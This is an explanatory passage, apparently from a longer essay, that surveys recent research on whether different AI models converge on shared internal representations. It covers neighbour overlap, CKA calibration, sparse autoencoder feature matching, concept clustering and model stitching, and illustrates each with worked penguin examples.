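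The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but the reverse is not true. Gröger and colleagues present it as a refinement and say that calibrated scores can be evidence of convergence but not proof.

### Neighbours among millions of pictures

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a penguin picture may not be very similar to it. If there are only three other penguins, both models may list those three and then whatever other birds there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. The table shows the overlap between the neighbours found by an image model, DINOv2, and those found by a language model, OpenLLaMA.

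| Neighbours counted | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, each model's nearest neighbours are closer, but they differ between the two models. For a picture of a car, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that mentions the same make. The overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the level expected by chance. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree however large the collection was.

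The drop didn't occur between two language models or two image models, whose overlaps were still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The overlap between the image model and the language model also stayed stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of its size. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that those neighbourhoods were never really local. On their reading, image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

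They also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models. The trend partly held when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. When they measured it by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models shared no more neighbours with DINOv2 than the end of the original trend would suggest. Extending the old trend line also predicted this overlap less accurately than using the newer models' average. The image models were all versions of DINOv2, so better image models might still increase the overlap.

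Missing detail in the captions could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues gave photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Image and language models then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA.

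Another result from the same experiment makes the division between broad categories and details less clear. RSA between image and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two image models when only photographs of the same class were compared, and about 84 per cent (0.79 against 0.94) when only the average positions of the classes were compared. Image and language models therefore seem to agree nearly as well about which penguins look alike as about which kinds of animal do. The sharp drop in agreement among 15 million pictures may reflect disagreement about the very closest matches more than about detail in general.

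### Which inputs are related, and how closely

You et al. object to the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how similar the inputs are. When one measure keeps its trend and the other loses it, we can't tell which of these two differences is responsible.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, we go through the pairs from closest to furthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. In the example with the robin, penguin, trout and truck, the trees are:

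- Model A: robin–penguin, penguin–trout, trout–truck.
- Model B: penguin–trout, robin–penguin, robin–truck.

Two of the three links are the same, so the tree overlap is 0.67.

On the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap increased with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. You et al. take this as evidence that models also converge globally when we compare only which inputs are related.

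They then required the distances to agree as well. After adjusting for the overall scale of each space, they gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost 0 when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, average neighbour overlap fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original level, and tree overlap fell to 83, 35 and 6 per cent.

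A stricter test has to produce lower scores, so the drop alone doesn't show much. The change in the trend is more informative, because larger models lost most of their advantage over smaller ones as the tolerance shrank, both for neighbours and for trees. The same pattern appeared when You and colleagues compared video models with language models. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, but much less on the distances between them.

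### Are the studies answering the same question?

*From Plato to Aristotle*, a later paper that re-examines all four studies, argues that they seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. A weak test requires only that each input have the same nearest neighbours in both models. A stronger one requires both models to put all the distances between inputs in the same order, and the strongest requires those distances to be equal. The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies equal distances, but the main evidence for the hypothesis is neighbour overlap, which is close to the weakest test.

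Two models can easily pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, two contrastive training methods applied to the same data can produce two models in which one's distances are an increasing function of the other's. For example, squared distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 in one model might become 0.36, 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. All neighbours and spanning trees match because the distances are in the same order. This would explain You and colleagues' results even if the same things are most alike in both models. However, tests on trained networks outside the simplified setting contradicted several of the theory's predictions, so we can't assume this happens in large models.

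The paper also questions whether spanning trees provide separate evidence of global agreement. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example with four inputs, those links make up the whole tree in both models. In the paper's pairs of image and language models, they made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but the paper found no clear sign that they increased with model size.

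Koepke and colleagues kept ten neighbours while adding millions of pictures to their collections, which makes the test finer, so at least part of the collapse comes from the change of scale. They would probably accept this, since they describe the test in the same way. The disagreement is over whether models have to pass the finer test before we say they have converged.

The most important criticism concerns Gröger and colleagues' result for CKA. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, so a threshold set from the best scores after shuffling may come from a different pair of layers than the best score before shuffling. For example, the best-matching layers might have a chance threshold of 0.30 in both a small and a large model, while another layer in the large model has a threshold of 0.45.

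| Model | Best raw score | Calibrated with its own layers' threshold | Calibrated with the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Large | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The larger model is more similar to the image model under the first calibration and less similar under the second, although its representations haven't changed. In LLaMA-1, a real family of language models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When the researchers used middle or final layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction.

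The calibration is still valid for its main purpose, which is to keep us from mistaking chance for agreement. But it may not compare models of different sizes fairly, so the loss of the CKA trend is weak evidence against global convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* concludes that the question remains open, which seems right.

### What to expect from a single pair

The dispute matters less if A and B receive the same kind of input. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, two image models from different families had an RSA score of about 0.82. If A and B are both good image models, a score of 0.80 on ordinary photographs is roughly what we should expect before knowing anything about their concepts of a penguin. To learn about those concepts, we need inputs on which typical models disagree.

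We should expect an image model and a language model to both represent penguins as more similar to puffins than to lorries, but they may not give the same closest match for a particular picture when there is a large collection to match it against. A low score on a test of whether their closest matches agree would be normal, and would not show that the models lack a shared concept of a penguin.

Expected agreement also depends on how common the concept is. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, sorted English words by frequency and compared language models with models built to represent text, in groups of 500 words. The models shared more neighbours for common words than for rare ones, and the decline was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The error in an average usually behaves this way, and if that applies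 here, a word 100 times rarer has ten times the error. The pattern remained among words that every model reads as one token, and within a single part of speech. We should therefore expect models to agree less about razorbills than about penguins, even if they learn in the same way.

We know less about other kinds of system. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested models that learn to predict how an environment changes. It reports evidence of convergence, but also limits that depend on the models' architecture. Huh and colleagues noted that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence as images and text.

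### One world or one internet?

Whether the next pair of models will agree depends partly on why earlier pairs did. If models become alike because they describe the same world, those trained on completely different data should agree too. But models trained on different data might agree less if the likeness comes from learning from the same websites.

Bangachev and colleagues list several problems with the formula behind the argument from one world. Things may occur together at different rates in pictures and in text. For example, nearly every photograph of a penguin shows its black-and-white feathers, but few sentences about penguins mention them. The formula also requires a representation with a few thousand dimensions to reproduce the relations among billions of items, and the researchers know of no evidence that those relations are simple enough. Finally, the formula is derived for contrastive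 learning, and it isn't clear that it applies to models that learn by predicting the next word.

Shared data can explain much of the same evidence. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect models to agree about broad categories. Different training text can also make models less alike. Parra's small language models trained on English stories were less like those trained on code than two untrained copies were like each other. But stories and code differ in subject as well as source, so this result fits both explanations. A better test would be to train models on separate collections that cover the same things, such as two sets of wildlife photographs with no pictures, photographers or websites in common.

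Bangachev and colleagues looked for causes of agreement by relating it to ten properties of the models across 435 pairs of representations. Agreement was higher when both models had trained on a lot of data, when both were recent, and when both were text models rather than one text model and one image model. These properties tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Two models can also each train on a lot of data without sharing much of it.

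Shared architecture may explain more of the agreement than the later studies suggest, though not all of it, since Huh and colleagues found agreement between image models of various designs. All 17 image models and all the language models in the 204 pairs were transformers, so those pairs don't show whether a very different design would converge too. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to make systems that reason like people, and favour designs that suit existing hardware. Either habit could make models more alike without bringing their representations closer to reality.

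Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that models share a simple linear structure. They suggest that every model represents an object approximately as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes:

representation = A(Z × M) + noise.

Z lists which attributes the object has and is the same for all models. M contains the weight a model gives each attribute, and A contains the direction the model uses for it. A penguin might have the attributes "bird", "swims", "black and white" and "lives in the cold". If a model uses nearly perpendicular directions and equal weights, the similarity between two objects is proportional to the number of attributes they share. A puffin that shares three of the penguin's four attributes would be more similar to the penguin than a seal that shares two.

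This could explain why models agree more about neighbours than about distances. Different weights change all the distances, but objects that share many attributes usually stay close. Neighbours can still change if the weights differ enough. A model that gives heavy weight to living in the cold might put the penguin next to the seal, even though its list of attributes is the same.

To test the idea, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model, a network that rewrites a representation using a few active features out of many. The features should correspond roughly to attributes. The test covered 30 representations of captioned photographs, some of the images and some of the text. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the features than for the original representations, especially between images and text. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that received the same kind of input.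 Subtracting each model's average representation also increased agreement for every pair, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from an offset unrelated to individual objects.

The experiment supports the view that the models share something like a list of attributes. The largest model had only four billion parameters, though, and sparse autoencoders don't always recover clean attributes. More importantly, linear structure doesn't explain why models share attributes. Two models could represent a penguin with the same attributes because penguins have those attributes or because both models were trained on the same descriptions of penguins.

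Shared data and a shared world both seem necessary to explain the results, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. I would therefore expect two models to agree less if their training data had little in common.

### What are the shared representations about?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if all capable models converged on the same distances, this wouldn't show what the representations are about, or that they describe reality.

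Their argument starts from a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987 for the idea that a state represents dogs because dogs cause it. The light reflected from a dog also causes the state, and in poor light a horse might too. So we can't tell from causes alone whether the state represents dogs and is mistaken about the horse, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is not mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

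Measures such as CKA and neighbour overlap compare only patterns of similarity. If models A and B both place a distant puffin among the penguins, these measures count that as agreement. They don't show whether both models have mistaken the puffin for a penguin or whether both have a concept that covers any small black-and-white bird at a distance.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie content to function. On these theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Older versions derived functions from evolution, which would exclude AI models. They also had trouble with Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning in a swamp creates an exact copy of a man by chance. This copy, Swampman, has no evolutionary history, so on those versions none of his thoughts would be about anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions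 to arise from learning as well. On his view, Swampman's states would begin to represent things once feedback from the world had shaped how he used them, and a trained network's states could come to represent things in the same way.

The objection works against the strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models are discovering the structure of reality itself. As Landau and Keren accept, it doesn't rule out the more modest reading that models converge on similar statistics of their data. They also take Gröger and colleagues' work as a sign that the problem has practical consequences, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. But accidental matches are a separate problem, because calibration can remove them without showing whether a representation is about penguins or about ice.

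According to the argument, a representation's content depends on what the rest of the system does with it, which is a reason to test A and B for a shared role as well as shared relations. Landau and Keren recommend studying representations in particular tasks and tracing which parts of a model use them.

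## Looking for the same individual concept in both models

Two models can get a high similarity score for a whole layer and still represent penguins differently, because only a few of the inputs used to compute the score involve penguins. To test one concept, researchers first have to find it in each model. Looking at single units rarely works, since one unit might respond to both penguins and piano keys. Researchers suspect this happens because networks store more concepts than they have units, so they look for concepts in combinations of units.

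### Splitting a representation into features

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe its usual form:

1. Take the list of activations h that the model computes for one input at one layer.
2. Turn it into a longer list of feature strengths, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In a popular version called TopK, it keeps only the k largest.
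3. Rebuild the activations from these strengths, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has its own direction in the activation space. This step multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty for using many features),

where α sets how much the penalty counts. TopK can do without the penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.

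For a picture of a penguin, the strengths might be 3 for a "bird" feature, 2 for a "black and white" feature and 0 for thousands of others. The rebuilt activations are three times the bird direction plus twice the black-and-white direction. Researchers learn what a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding from a few features, so a feature may not correspond to anything we would call a concept.

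### Pairing features from two dictionaries

The full set of feature directions is called a dictionary. If A and B each have their own dictionary, we can compare how their features respond to the same inputs, but not the directions themselves, because the two activation spaces have different axes. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) extracts concepts from each model separately and assumes that concepts that encode the same information should have correlated strengths over the same images.

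The table gives invented strengths for one feature in A and two candidates in B.

| Picture | A's feature | B's feature 7 | B's feature 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin on ice | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Penguin on sand | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Puffin on a cliff | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seal on ice | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's feature correlates at 0.96 with B's feature 31 and at 0.33 with B's feature 7, so feature 31 is the better match. But without the penguin on sand and the seal on ice, the correlations would be 0.94 for feature 31 and 1.00 for feature 7. We would then have matched A's penguin feature with B's ice feature.

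As with the search for matching layers, the best match among thousands of features will correlate fairly well by luck, so we should choose the pairs on half of the inputs and test them on the other half. We also have to decide whether two features in A can match the same feature in B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, while a simpler rule gives each feature in A its best match in B and allows repeats.

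### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid the matching step by training a single dictionary for all the models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own encoder and decoder but made them use the same list of features. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations for a batch of images, and used the resulting features to rebuild every model's activations for those images. They minimised the total error across all the models. Each feature therefore has the same number in every model, and it remains in use after training only if it helps rebuild the models' activations.

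They trained 6,144 features on the last layers of three image models: DinoV2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns from images and their captions; and a ViT trained to classify photographs. To see whether the models shared a feature, they first compared how often it was active in each. Their score, firing entropy, is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. If it is active equally often in two models and never in the third, the score is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group scored around 0.6, which suggests that they were active much more often in two of the models than in the third.

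A feature could be active on 300 images in each model even if no single image activated it in all three. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also computed how often all three models activated a feature on the same part of the same image. For roughly the 100 most important features, when a given model activated the feature, all three did so 50 to 80 per cent of the time. The overall figures were much lower, at 27 per cent for DinoV2, 33 for ViT and 34 for SigLIP. Models that share a dictionary therefore don't necessarily use its features on the same inputs.

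They also report that more important features tend to be more widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and the number of times all three models activated it together. Part of this correlation comes from how the two numbers are defined. Importance depends on a feature's average strength, so both numbers tend to be higher for features that are active often.

Some features were active only in DinoV2. Many of these responded to perspective, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, which fits a model trained to recognise the same scene in different views. But a shared dictionary is not ideal for finding such differences, because its training favours features that help with every model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same problem in crosscoders, another kind of shared dictionary, which almost never learn features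 exclusive to one model. Its solution is to reserve some features for A, some for B and the rest for both. Each reserved set might still learn its own penguin feature, so it is worth correlating features between the two sets across shared inputs before concluding that a concept belongs to only one model.

### Matching items and matching distributions

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that researchers use "concept alignment" to mean several things. One is translation, where we encode A's activations for a picture as features, decode them with B's decoder, and get B's activations for that picture. Another is concept consistency, where A's encoder and B's encoder produce the same features for the same picture. Translation can work without consistency because a dictionary has more features than the layer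 has units, so different lists of features can produce the same activations. For example, A's features for a picture of a penguin might rebuild B's activations correctly even though B's own encoder would have used other features.

Either property can hold item by item or only for the distribution as a whole. If it holds item by item, it also holds for the distribution. Suppose that 5 per cent of the pictures show penguins and 5 per cent show camels. If a feature is active on the penguins in A and on the camels in B, its distribution is identical in both models, although it never responds to the same picture in both.

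To test how much this matters, Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different objectives on DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT. They scored translation and consistency separately, using tests such as whether a concept learned in one model also worked in another. Every version in the table also had to reconstruct each model's own activations.

| Additional objective | Translation | Consistency |
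|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation, item by item | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency, item by item | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, item by item | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Translation, distributions only | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Consistency, distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, distributions plus 1 in 1,000 items paired | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Both, distributions plus 1 in 100 items paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

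Matching distributions alone never produced any consistency. When translation was the only other objective, matching distributions raised the translation score to 0.52, but the translated activations for a given picture were still no closer to the real ones than the average activations were. Pairing one item in 100 did as well on translation as pairing all of them, and better on consistency. So a few shared inputs are more useful for comparing A and B than a large collection of unpaired ones.

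A round trip from A to B and back is also a poor test. If we translate A's concept of a penguin into B's concept of a camel and then back, we end up where we started even though the translation was wrong. Training for accurate round trips gave scores of only 0.07 for translation and 0.00 for consistency.

The study also exposed a weakness in crosscoders, which add up the outputs of the models' encoders to get one list of features. The consistency score was 0.79 with the combined list but 0.00 when each encoder produced its own. The agreement came from adding the outputs together, so we should run the encoders separately before saying that both models have a feature.

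To check the scores against human judgement, Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model. The participants then chose between two sets of images from another model, one of which belonged to the same feature. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times higher for features with high alignment scores than for features from autoencoders trained without alignment. If people were right half the time with the unaligned features, they would be right about 73 per cent of the time with the high-scoring ones.

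The framework assumes that independently trained models recover the same underlying concepts. This is a version of the Platonic hypothesis, and it is part of what we want to find out about A and B. In a reassuring experiment on artificial data, researchers gave two systems some shared factors and some private ones, and training for item-by-item translation recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. With real models, we don't know beforehand which factors are shared, so we can't check the result in the same way.

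### Concepts as clusters

A sparse autoencoder represents each concept as a direction, but a concept might occupy a curved region that no single direction describes well. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a region of any shape and find such regions by clustering:

1. Record the activations for many image patches and compress them to 50 dimensions, keeping close patches close.
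2. Find the dense groups and treat each one as a concept. Patches that belong to no group count as noise.
3. Give every patch a score from 0 to 1 for its membership of each concept.
4. For every two patches, compute how similar their memberships are in A and how similar they are in B. The alignment score is 1 minus the average difference between these two numbers.

If membership is all or nothing, step 4 means counting the pairs that both models treat the same way. Suppose A groups the robin with the penguin and leaves the trout and the truck on their own, while B groups the penguin with the trout. The models disagree about two of the six pairs, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. You can use the same calculation to compare one concept from A with one from B and find which concepts match, and the Hungarian algorithm can then pair them up.

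Vielhaben and colleagues used this to compare four image models with the same architecture but different training. DINO and MAE, which learned without labels or captions, were more similar to each other than to the model trained on labels or the one trained on captions. All the models were more similar in their early layers than in their later ones. In the sixth layer, DINO and MAE shared concepts including zebra stripes and blurriness, while a concept for fountains and fog had no close counterpart.

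The clustering varies from run to run. Two runs on the same model had an agreement score of only about 0.84 in the later layers, so a score of 0.80 between two models would be close to the highest we could expect in practice.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues applied the method to language models. They clustered 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences for each model. To compare models that split words differently, they matched tokens by the characters each token covers. Qwen models of different sizes aligned strongly with one another, especially at similar relative depths. Llama 8B and Qwen 8B aligned much less, although a faint version of the same pattern remained. This suggests that findings about a concept in one Qwen model are a better guide to another Qwen model than to Llama. However, they compared only one pair of models from different families, and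 the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training data, tokenizer and design.

Raw alignment scores can also be misleadingly high. In these language models, only about 45 per cent of tokens typically belonged to any cluster. If membership were all or nothing, two unrelated sets of small clusters with the same share of unclustered tokens would still score about 0.63, because they would agree on many pairs of tokens by chance. Comparing the score with a permutation baseline would reveal this.

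Specht and colleagues did use such a baseline to test whether models apply the same concepts to English sentences and their Mandarin translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap for Qwen3-4B was 0.245 with the correct translations and 0.196 after shuffling them. For GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, the scores were 0.141 and 0.140. Most of the raw overlap in Qwen and nearly all of it in GPT-2 therefore did not depend on the sentences being translations of each other.

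### Features that fail to reappear

If A has a penguin feature and B doesn't seem to, the difference may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if two matching methods paired it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, and 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

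Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability in one layer of GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The unstable ones were active less often, tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments, and contributed little to rebuilding the activations.

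Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. We can describe any place on a map by how far north and east it lies, or by how far north-east and north-west. Both pairs cover the whole map, but they have no direction in common. Similarly, two dictionaries can contain the same information about penguins but divide it differently between features.

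The control is to train several new dictionaries on A and check whether its penguin feature reappears. If it reappears in nine out of ten and has no match in any of ten dictionaries trained on B, the models themselves probably differ. If it reappears in only three out of ten, its absence from one dictionary for B is very weak evidence that the models differ.

This control would also help interpret a result from Thasarathan and colleagues. They compared their shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model separately, and only 23 to 38 per cent of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that shared training may discover concepts that separate training misses. But two dictionaries trained separately on the same model might not overlap much more than that.

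#### Features that split or merge

Even a stable concept can look different in two dictionaries if one divides it more finely. Suppose that 20 of 200 pictures show penguins, and A has a feature that is equally active on all 20. B has one feature for the ten swimming penguins and another for the ten standing ones. A's feature correlates at only 0.69 with each of B's, so with a threshold of 0.7 we would conclude that B has no penguin feature. If we add B's two features together, their sum has a correlation of 1 with A's feature.

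We can detect splitting by predicting each of A's features from a small group of B's features instead of just one, and vice versa. The groups have to stay small, and we should test them on new inputs, because a large enough group could fit almost anything. Allowing two features to share a partner helps find merged features but not split ones.

A specific feature can also keep a general one from activating. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that begin with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature activates instead. Similarly, A's "bird" feature might respond to every bird except penguins. We might then conclude that A doesn't treat penguins as birds, when its dictionary has only moved that information into the penguin feature. To check, we can train a simple readout on A's original activations to separate other birds from non-birds. If it also classifies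 penguins as birds, the information is still in those activations.

#### Features missing from a small dictionary

Dictionary size can also produce a false difference. If A's dictionary has 16,000 features and B's has 2,000, B's may have room for "bird" but not for "penguin". Using the same size for both doesn't always fix this, because one model may need more features than the other to describe the same pictures. Making both dictionaries larger isn't a complete solution either, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less from one run to the next.

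A better approach is to train dictionaries of several sizes for both models and see whether the missing feature turns up. We can also train a simple readout directly on B's activations to predict when A's penguin feature is active. If the readout succeeds on new pictures, including penguins away from the ice, B's layer contains the information and B's dictionary left it out. Testing whether B uses that information requires a separate experiment, in which we change the information and watch the output.

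### Labels written by another model

Thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to name them. Specht and colleagues gave a Mistral model up to 20 tokens from each cluster, some example sentences and the likely next tokens, and asked for a label of two to six words. If we then match features labelled "penguins" in A and B, we are again comparing descriptions, with the added problem that neither A nor B wrote them.

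The labels of two concepts can be a poor guide to how closely they match. When Specht and colleagues matched concepts between two training stages of the same language model, one of the closest matches was between "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols", with a matching cost of 0.00007. Two concepts both labeled "definite article" had a cost of 0.0048, almost 70 times higher.

The labels may not fully explain the results. The mismatch score for two unrelated clusters is roughly the sum of the shares of tokens that belong to them, so two small clusters score low even if they are unrelated. The smallest clusters the method allowed had 50 tokens out of 100,000, and two unrelated clusters of that size would score only about 0.001. "Definite article" covers some of the most common words in English, so even a good match for it scores high. Shuffling the tokens for each pair of concepts controls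 for this by showing whether the real score is well below the shuffled one.

A good label doesn't show that a feature is a stable part of the model either. Paulo and Belrose scored labels by how well they predicted which texts would activate a feature. The label for one feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, but the feature had no real counterpart in a second run on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which features from untrained language models also received plausible labels. Running the labelling procedure on an untrained copy of A would show how easily it produces convincing labels.

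We can test whether a label applies to both models by using it to predict which inputs activate the matched feature in B. We give a judge the label of A's feature and some new inputs, half of which activate B's feature, and ask the judge to pick out the inputs that do. Guessing would be right half the time. We then repeat the test with the label of a different feature from A, preferably a similar one, because a vague label like "animals" might do well with almost any feature that responds to an animal.

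### Testing held-out words without a dictionary

If we already know which concept we want to compare, we can do so without a dictionary. We fit a Procrustes rotation that aligns A's representations of some common words with B's, then test it on words we left out of the fit, because a rotation chosen to fit one set of words may fit others much less well.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used this approach to find out whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 small language models of the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted the rotation on 3,000 common English words and tested 1,000 others along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. For each contrast, they drew a line from one word to the other and measured where each concept fell along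 it.

We can do the same for a penguin between "bird" and "fish". The coordinates below are invented, and A's are those after the rotation.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Fish | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Penguin | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |

The line from bird to fish runs in the direction (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the direction with length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). The penguin's position along this line is

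- in A: 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4
- in B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

Both models place "bird" at 2.0 and "fish" at 7.0, but B places "penguin" closer to "fish". Penguin is 28 per cent of the way from bird to fish in A and 60 per cent of the way in B.

The difference in position is 1.6. As a baseline, Mukherjee and colleagues trained English-only models from different random seeds and subtracted the average difference between them. If two copies of A differed by 0.3 on the penguin, subtracting that would leave a difference of 1.3.

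The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons. When both models had seen the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with the same English documents and 0.18 with different ones. On average, the excess was largest in the middle layers. The importance of these shifts is hard to judge because the measure has no fixed maximum and the study didn't test the models' outputs. In the comparisons with shared documents, disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours exceeded the baseline by only 0.015 on average. Each bilingual condition also had only one random seed.

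The rotation contributed less to this result than the paper suggests. Mukherjee and colleagues measured each concept's position against a line drawn within the same model. Rotating a model turns the concept and the line together, so the position stays the same under any rotation. They therefore had to get the same average excess, 0.386, whether they fitted the rotation to the models' input representations or to those in later layers, but they take the match as a sign that the finding is robust. The rotation does make a difference if we use B's line for both models, or if we measure the direct distance between A's penguin and B's penguin, which is 2 in the example.

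A shift along the line can also come from a change at its ends. If B had an unusual representation of "fish", the penguin's position could change even if its own representation had not. Testing robins and trout on the same line would help separate these cases. If they shift too, the line has probably moved, but if only the penguin shifts, the difference probably concerns penguins. Several other contrasts are also worth testing, because a penguin can keep its place between "bird" and "fish" and still move between "wild" and "tame".

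## Testing whether a shared representation does the same work

Suppose one unit in A and one unit in B both have an activation of 1 for pictures of penguins and 0 for all other pictures, but every weight leading out of either unit is zero. Either unit's activation would indicate whether a picture shows a penguin, and the two units would match on a similarity measure. But changing their activations would not change either model's output, because neither model uses its unit.

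Real networks seldom have units as idle as these, but they do carry information that the task doesn't require, because much of the input survives from layer to layer regardless. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a simple readout trained on a layer's activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether both models use it the same way, we have to feed one model's representation into the other, or change the representation and observe the output.

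### Stitching

Geometric scores can't replace such tests. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two studies in which these scores often failed tests of function. Stitching tests directly whether B can use A's representation:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer.
2. Join the early part of A, the sender, to the late part of B, the receiver, through a simple map called the stitch.
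3. Keep both parts fixed and train only the stitch.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network on new inputs with B's own accuracy.

For an input x, the combined network computes

output = B_late(S × A_early(x) + c),

where training sets only the weights S and the offset c. The stitch can therefore rotate, stretch and shift A's representation, but little else. A more flexible stitch could learn the task by itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about A. Even a simple stitch learns something, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much by stitching from an untrained network.

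Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe two studies from 2021 that made it popular. Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues used a single stitch to closely match image networks that differed only in their starting weights. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak joined networks with the same design but different training, and lost very little accuracy. They used the name "Anna Karenina hypothesis", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. More recently, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* reported that several pairs of models could still plan successfully after stitching, although its stitches were small networks, which can do more than a linear map.

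### A stitch between colours and digits

A stitch can succeed even if the two networks carry different information. Suppose A ignores the animal in a picture and represents only the background, as (1, 0) for ice and (0, 1) for sand. B's later layers output "penguin" when given (0, 3) and "camel" when given (3, 0). A stitch that swaps A's two numbers and multiplies them by 3 turns A's representation of ice into B's representation of a penguin. If every penguin in the collection stands on ice and every camel on sand, the combined network labels every picture correctly.

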